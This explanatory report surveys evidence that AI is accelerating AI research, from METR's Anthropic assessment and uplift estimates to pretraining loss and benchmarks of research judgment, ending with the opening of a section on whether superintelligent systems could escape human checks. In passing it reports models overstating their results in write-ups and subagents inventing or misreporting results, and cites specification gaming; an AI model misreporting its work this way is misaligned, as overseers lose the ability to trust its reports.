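Software progress determines how much faster AI improves than growth in chips alone would allow, and that progress depends on how much AI already helps the people who develop it. Until late 2026, outsiders relied mostly on what AI companies chose to publish about themselves. Anthropic then let METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon tests, examine its internal records, and METR reported its findings on 5 November.

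### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not give them unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

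METR runs on donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Fast progress would impress investors and support Amodei's argument, so Anthropic had some reason to welcome the finding.

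The main measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On LessWrong, dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) reads the new trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

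Other analyses of the same data gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make 1.9 too high, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would probably make 1.4 too low. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

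METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Readers can compare the 1.9 with a published graph, but outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

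Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research were already close to a factor of 2. In August it told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

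Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the overall pace of progress, compared with the best sustained pace before AI helped much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

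### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

She estimates *labour uplift*, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with a fourfold uplift, the company would be equally happy to give up its AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in each hour. Having four times as many employees would be worth much less.

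Cotra's calculation has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as software. Cotra assumes that compute kept growing as before, so software had to supply all of the extra progress. Software must then have improved about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Finding better software takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of each. If compute for experiments stayed on its old path, labour had to grow by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times.
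3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than it did. The uplift therefore has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks it may have reached about 10.

She compares the result to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models, close to her figure, though she calls it very uncertain.

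Her starting range of 2.5 to 3 comes from a simple relation. If software supplies a share *s* of the growth in capability, then doubling that growth through software alone requires software to improve

1 + 1/*s*

times as fast. That is 3 if the share is a half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds. With the growth rates given earlier for leading developers (fivefold a year in training compute and threefold in software), *s* is about 0.41. Software would have to improve 3.5 times as fast, and squaring that gives an uplift of 12.

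But Anthropic may depend less on compute than those rates imply. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. That threshold is only about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If software supplied nearly all of Anthropic's progress, software would only have to improve twice as fast, and the uplift in the second step would be 4.

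The starting figure matters even more. The table below keeps Cotra's equal weights and sets software's share at half. It attributes 80% of the extra progress to AI, as METR does, and leaves out the allowance for harder ideas.

| Pace of progress compared with before | Software speedup due to AI | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 6 |
| 2.8 times | 3.9 times | 15 |

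Tenfold is a reasonable inference from METR's central estimate once ideas have become harder to find, but a poor one from its estimate for all developers.

The second step also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1, but Whitfill and Wu's estimates ranged from about zero to 2.58. At an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can at most double, so AI labour could hardly have made software improve 2.4 times as fast. If METR is right about both the pace and its cause, the shortage of chips for experiments has limited research less than the low estimates suggest. If the low estimates are right, something other than AI labour must have produced much of the acceleration.

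### Estimates from daily work

Estimates that start from what researchers do all day come out lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents, and concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what uplift it would imply. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, then in the simplest model the uplift is

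8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved most of their time away from coding, and AI must have made each hour of coding enormously more productive for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they would now spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller hourly gain would explain the eightfold increase.

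The quality of the code matters more. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and people may ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write. Adjusting for the extra lines, using a rough figure from an earlier METR trial, lowers the uplift to about 2. Kwa's preferred estimate is around 2.5, though others at METR disagree with it.

Kwa and Cotra disagree partly because Kwa considers what it takes to double research speed, while Cotra considers what it takes to double progress in the finished models. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling it takes an uplift of 3.5. Doubling progress in the finished models requires research to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5 to 7 by the same formula. The remaining gap could come from harder ideas, from AI's help with work other than code,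 or from better models, since Kwa's data end in the spring and Cotra's estimate is for the autumn. Otherwise, the uplift was probably smaller than Cotra thinks. Kwa's 2.5 is very close to the 2.7 in the table's first row, which assumes that progress sped up only 1.4-fold.

The survey evidence is inconclusive. According to The Decoder, 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate in March 2026 that AI had raised their output fourfold, which the company thought a little high. In a METR survey published in May, engineers and researchers reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Kwa recalls an experiment from early 2025 in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Anthropic's staff have far better tools and more practice with them, but the experiment is a good reason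 to treat their reported 12-fold uplift cautiously.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of these figures, in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

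AI leading 26% of the work is weak evidence for a tenfold uplift. If that 26% took no human time and the rest went on as before, researchers would finish their work only 1.35 times as fast. To reach ten times, AI would also have to make the other 74% go more than seven times as fast. AI does help with work that people lead, so a tenfold uplift is possible.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. In October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

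The completion rate doubled to 46% in seven months and can hardly double again, so the odds of success show the trend better. They rose from 0.30 to 0.85 over that period, and a similar proportional rise over the next seven months would bring the completion rate to about 71% by May 2027. If researchers give better agents harder work, as they probably do, the completion rate will understate the improvement.

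### Pretraining loss

Both test scores and task completion depend on everything developers do to a model after pretraining. *Pretraining loss* measures the result of the first stage of training alone. To calculate it, one has the model predict a text it has not seen, fragment by fragment, takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct fragment, and averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would reach zero. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 on OpenAI's test corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the right fragment.

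Companies rarely publish these figures, because they show competitors how far ahead or behind a company is. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, hoping that a shared measure would help companies agree on when to slow down. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss data and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gives to the right text fragment rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it. METR now estimates that the decline became 4 to 10 times as fast, depending on how one fits the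 trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The speedup is surprising because standard scaling laws predict that each tenfold increase in compute will lower the loss by less than the one before. Raschka sees the record as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, and the data are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers had already got most of the gains from pretraining.

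Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's loss curve going back to its first Claude model. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. It suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

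Kaplan's main point is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, since developers measure it before that stage begins. His comparison of OpenAI's models, which the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out, illustrates how large those gains can be:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

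The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, more than a year's gain at Anthropic's old pace, while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text considerably better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning.

The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index showed a break in trend. In a research note on 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation. A model's test score depends on both the quality of its pretraining and how well it uses additional output, for example by reasoning at length before it answers. The balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models. The indices let models write as much as they need, so gains in reasoning could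 have kept scores rising while loss was flat, and gains in pretraining could have done so once loss began to fall.

METR presents this as a hypothesis and says that its notes get less review than its reports. One test would be to make models answer immediately. If the hypothesis is right, their scores should then follow pretraining loss more closely, and the sevenfold speedup in loss greatly overstates how much faster OpenAI's models are improving overall. A capability index can also keep rising in a straight line while the way developers make progress changes greatly.

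### Explanations that need less from AI

OpenAI's loss could have fallen quickly without much help from AI. gw (2026) says in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, that it was widely understood that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model from around March 2026, near the break in the curve, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the ideas its researchers had accumulated, and then trained a few larger models on chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

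The numbers are consistent with gw's account. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.12 between February and November 2026. It fell by about 0.04 in the two years before that, at the old pace. The total is 0.16 in two and three-quarter years, or roughly 0.06 a year. OpenAI could therefore have been improving its methods at a steady 0.06 a year, with the benefits of two years' work arriving late. Anthropic's curve was less flat before 2026 and bends less sharply afterwards, which also fits gw's account, since Anthropic had no such backlog.

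*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, offers a different explanation for Anthropic's speedup. The Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in 2024, when companies started training models to reason at length, but nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep. Each company has thus sped up once, by about the same factor. Coding agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's speedup in 2024, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may be only the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

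This is a serious challenge to METR's 80%, and outsiders can't fully answer it without the redacted evidence. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI mattered more at the start. The loss curve is some evidence against the challenge. Reinforcement learning barely affects pretraining loss, so if it were the whole explanation, Anthropic's loss should not have fallen faster in 2026. It seems to have, but the change is too unclear to be strong evidence.

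Others suspect that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its pace didn't otherwise change. Mythos, which Anthropic first used internally in early 2026, was larger than the company's previous models and scored well above the old trend. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out, because adding the recent ones raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

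A jump could still explain part of the increase in slope. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. That still leaves more than half of the increase unexplained. McCandlish's figures make it less likely that Anthropic simply used far more compute, though he was describing most models and did not say whether they included Mythos.

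The tests may also exaggerate the speedup. Developers train models on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, so an index of those benchmarks will rise faster than general ability. Epoch AI found no acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not recently focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks. If Anthropic's 2026 gains follow the same pattern, its models may be improving quickly on well-specified tasks without a similar improvement in judgment.

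None of these explanations rules out a contribution from AI. Coding agents could have helped OpenAI repair its pretraining and Anthropic expand its reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Tenobrus, whom he identifies as a member of METR, as saying that more efficient use of compute appears to be a very large part of the acceleration. AI should be useful for finding such improvements, but people were also finding them before AI could help.

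### A jump or a compounding trend

If the acceleration was temporary, Anthropic's progress should soon return to its old pace. If AI that improves AI is now driving it, progress should become faster still. On METR's figures, the year from October 2026 to October 2027 would look roughly like this:

| What happened in 2026 | Rise in AECI over the next year |
|---|---|
| A single jump, now over | 15 points |
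| A jump, then a moderately faster trend (dprkay's fit) | 25 points |
| A change to a faster but steady trend | 29 points |
| The start of a compounding trend, with the pace rising another 1.9-fold | 55 points |

A steady pace of 29 points would still be significant. In the standard model of research, a one-time boost to researchers' productivity raises the pace only temporarily, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. The pace would then drift back from 29 towards 15. Cotra points out that AI's contribution would have to keep growing to hold the pace at 29, unless compute grew faster. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis as well.

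Telling these patterns apart will take several months. A steady trend of 29 points a year adds about 7 points a quarter, while the compounding trend in the table would add about 11 in its first quarter and 17 in its fourth. One strong quarter would prove little, because new models arrive irregularly and METR still had a range of 1.5 to 2.8 after a year of data. By July 2027, the steady trend would have added about 22 points and the compounding trend about 38, a difference that should be easy to see.

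If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall by about 0.06 a year once the company has used up its stored ideas and spare computing power. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year or more through 2027, two lost years of pretraining would no longer explain the pace.

Anthropic's newest figures do not yet show a slowdown. Its curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores clearly above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心. Either a compounding trend or one unusually large training run would produce a result like this. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead of dates. On such a chart, a model that improved only through more compute would lie on the same curve as older models, while one that improved through better methods or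 data would lie below it.

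## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgment?

For AI progress to keep compounding, AI will eventually have to take over the parts of research that people still do. Many of these require judgment, such as choosing which problem to work on, deciding when to abandon an approach, or telling whether a surprising result means anything. Reinforcement learning has trouble with such decisions because nobody can score them quickly. A research direction may take a year to produce results, luck affects the outcome, and experts may still disagree afterwards about whether it was a good choice.

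If skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgment, LLMs can keep improving in all areas, including AI research. Otherwise, people will have to keep directing the work, however good the models become at mathematics and programming.

### Beyond the human level in mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) govern the spacing of the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann guessed that all the important zeros lie on a single line, and for 167 years nobody could prove it. Alpöge and Claude's proof also covers a generalised version, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both results, as well as a version of the proof with 76,000 lines instead of 17 million.

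On 23 November, three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 grid, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, but a shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand arithmetic steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this result, "for now", the most important of the year in computational complexity.

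Finding a long proof takes a kind of judgment, because a model has to decide which intermediate results are worth proving long before it knows whether they will help. LLMs have learned to do this well enough to settle problems that generations of experts could not. This is good evidence that training on checkable answers also improves decisions that nobody scores individually.

But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof checker catches every mistake and a model can try many routes and discard the ones that fail. People had also chosen both problems decades earlier, and Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so the proofs are weak evidence of how well an LLM would choose a problem for itself.

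### METR's longer and vaguer tasks

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's time horizons. METR times human experts on each task, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

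Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50%. If *b* is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon completes 10-hour tasks 80% of the time and 160-hour tasks 20% of the time.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon is now about a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year and would reach ten working weeks by November 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 LessWrong post, had estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months, down from 7 months in METR's original estimate. The post predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing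 budgets, but by late 2026 the trend had hardly slowed.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the time humans take on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those human times, as large as the usual spread between people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might really be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

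Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the human time. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore required little improvement in the models, but this doesn't explain the recent growth, which is well past 30 minutes.

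Models did worse on those of METR's new tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Yet METR also rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if the bar is lower than real usefulness, but the change in rating is still an improvement.

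Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two have the highest scores on its capabilities index.

### Handing over a whole research question

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. People had recently found a good one, which two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

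Two newer models already knew about the human method and did better, but they still did not fully solve the task, so a lack of ideas may not have been the earlier models' only obstacle. Fable 5's score may be misleadingly low, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

That restriction is also why Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 instead in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles what a model was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips to produce a paper. The researchers who had written the original paper on that question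 then graded the agent's paper.

The authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. They started with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five hours. When an AI reviewer rejected draft after draft, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, when they should have started again. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

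When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, but it used up the $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had only six days, much less time than the human authors had. The core team, which includes Narayanan, acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Before the runs, however, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors. That didn't happen, and almost all the failures were failures of judgment.

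### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure one part of judgment separately from programming skill. A model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, always the same one, writes and runs the code. The model never touches the code, so better programming can't raise its score. The eight tasks include selecting training text and training a small language model, and each attempt has 40 hours on a single high-end chip.

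For comparison, 24 researchers did the same tasks with the same AI coder. At least two researchers attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best attempt. They then compared how much chip time a model and that researcher needed to reach the same score. If the researcher used 20 hours of chip time and the model used 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with more than $9,000 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

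The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. Both trends can be true because scores usually rise slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score much sooner. On these tasks AI is now faster than very good researchers, but its final results are not much better than theirs.

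Another AI compared 540 of the models' solutions with published work and found none with a genuinely new component. The human experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so this is not strong evidence of a limit on the models' creativity. Combining known methods may have been the best strategy with 40 hours on one chip.

The models' worst recurring mistake was counting random variation in scores as progress. The strongest human researchers measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

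### Choosing what to work on

Every task in TasteVal comes with a problem already chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests something closer to choosing a problem. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each researcher first scored the proposals alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a confident researcher rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, and a model has to pick the higher-rated one.

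Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%; guessing would give 50%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5's lead over guessing could be luck, but its shortfall from the researchers' estimated 77% probably isn't.

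Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, as they seem to be, it was right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Developers could probably train models not to do this.

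Newer models have not done better so far. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun in which two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models are much stronger than Fable 5's contemporaries at most other things.

A low score on TASTE means that a model disagrees with experts, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong, because nobody has carried out the proposals to find out which were better. The experts also often disagreed with each other. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion, and it reached 77% only after they talked and the less confident or closer ratings were removed.

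Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same problem in political science. They had 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, propose studies of American politics. AI and human graders compared each proposal with a condensed paper by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's 9% of the time. Almost all the Anthropic and OpenAI models released in 2026 beat them more often than not, though many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and methods have improved since. The models' research questions usually lost, but the human graders had no consistent view of which questions were better, so it is unclear what a model would have to do to win.

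### A delay or a limit

Judgment may be improving as coding did, only later, or it may depend on something that present training methods can't provide.

The evidence on experiment design suggests that working without a clear score sets models back by months rather than making the task impossible. In one version of TasteVal, models received no scores while they worked and had only a general description of what a good solution would do. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell to 49% of its usual value. At a doubling every three months, that loss is like using a model about three months older. The multiplier for Opus 4.5, from an earlier generation, fell by a similar proportion. This version had only four tasks, so the estimate is rough.

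Models have also started to come up with new ideas, where earlier ones only adjusted settings. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a contest to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule, while a Fable model introduced new ideas.

Some skills are improving more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. A crude baseline is to guess that the next score will equal the last one. The best models have closed about half the gap between that baseline's error and the smallest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030.

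The best evidence for a limit comes from attempts to train models to have better ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used an automated system to carry out a model's research ideas and reinforcement learning to reward the ones that worked. The average idea got better, but the best ideas did not, because the model converged on simple proposals that reliably earned some reward. This is a serious weakness because research depends heavily on the best ideas. However, when the study replaced reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search, which keeps the most successful ideas and builds on them, it cut the time for a small pretraining task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, so the model could still produce good ideas and the obstacle was the training method.

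Choosing problems is harder to train because there is no quick result to reward. Developers could use past research instead. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on 700,000 pairs of papers to judge which one would have more influence, as measured by citations. It did better than GPT-5.2, and a second model learned to propose ideas that should attract more citations. But papers attract citations for being fashionable as well as for being important, so a model trained on citations might be slow to recognise an unpopular idea that turns out to matter.

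If AI can recognise good research before it can produce it, developers could also use AI reviewers to provide the score, rewarding whatever they approve. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later criticised. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The TASTE results suggest that current models would be unreliable judges of research directions.

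A delay explains the results on experiment design well, but it is only a guess for the choice of problems, where models have not yet improved steadily enough for anyone to estimate how long the delay would be. A larger version of TASTE would help, particularly if researchers carried out some of the proposals and compared the results with the experts' and the models' preferences.

### How much judgment a research loop needs

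AI can greatly speed up research before it can judge well which directions to pursue. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled, and Cotra attributes this mostly to AI. At the time, people still chose the research directions, and the public models were barely better than chance on TASTE.

How far this can go without people depends on how much it costs to test an idea. Suppose one idea in 50 works. Someone who picks at random needs 50 tests on average to find a good one, while an expert whose choices work one time in five needs only 5. The 45 extra tests cost $4,500 at $100 each, which is negligible for an AI company, but $450 million if each test is a $10 million training run. Judgment therefore matters most for ideas that work only at large scale, because small experiments are a poor guide to them.

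Better judgment can also partly make up for a shortage of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI takeoff, the probability that better research judgment alone would cause a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill on short, single-chip tasks with clear scores grows at the same rate as skill at the frontier.

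A loop that runs without people also has to be reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had previously got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Misreading images caused 73% of the errors, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

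The drop to 86% may reflect only occasional slips. A model with a 3% chance of error on each try would be right five times in a row 86% of the time. But slips add up in a long project. A 20-step project with a 3% chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step has a 54% chance of finishing without any.

Checking can prevent much of this when a mistake is easy to recognise. In Kirgis and colleagues' runs, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. But it did not catch the weak research plan, even though its reviewers kept rejecting the paper.

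## Would a superintelligent system become overwhelmingly powerful?

An intelligence explosion could happen without producing a godlike AI. Suppose AI takes over all AI research, and its successors eventually outthink every human expert. They would still be programs running in data centres that people own and supply with electricity. To escape every human check, these systems would also have to use their intelligence to gain control over people, machines and materials.

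### Routes that nobody can foresee

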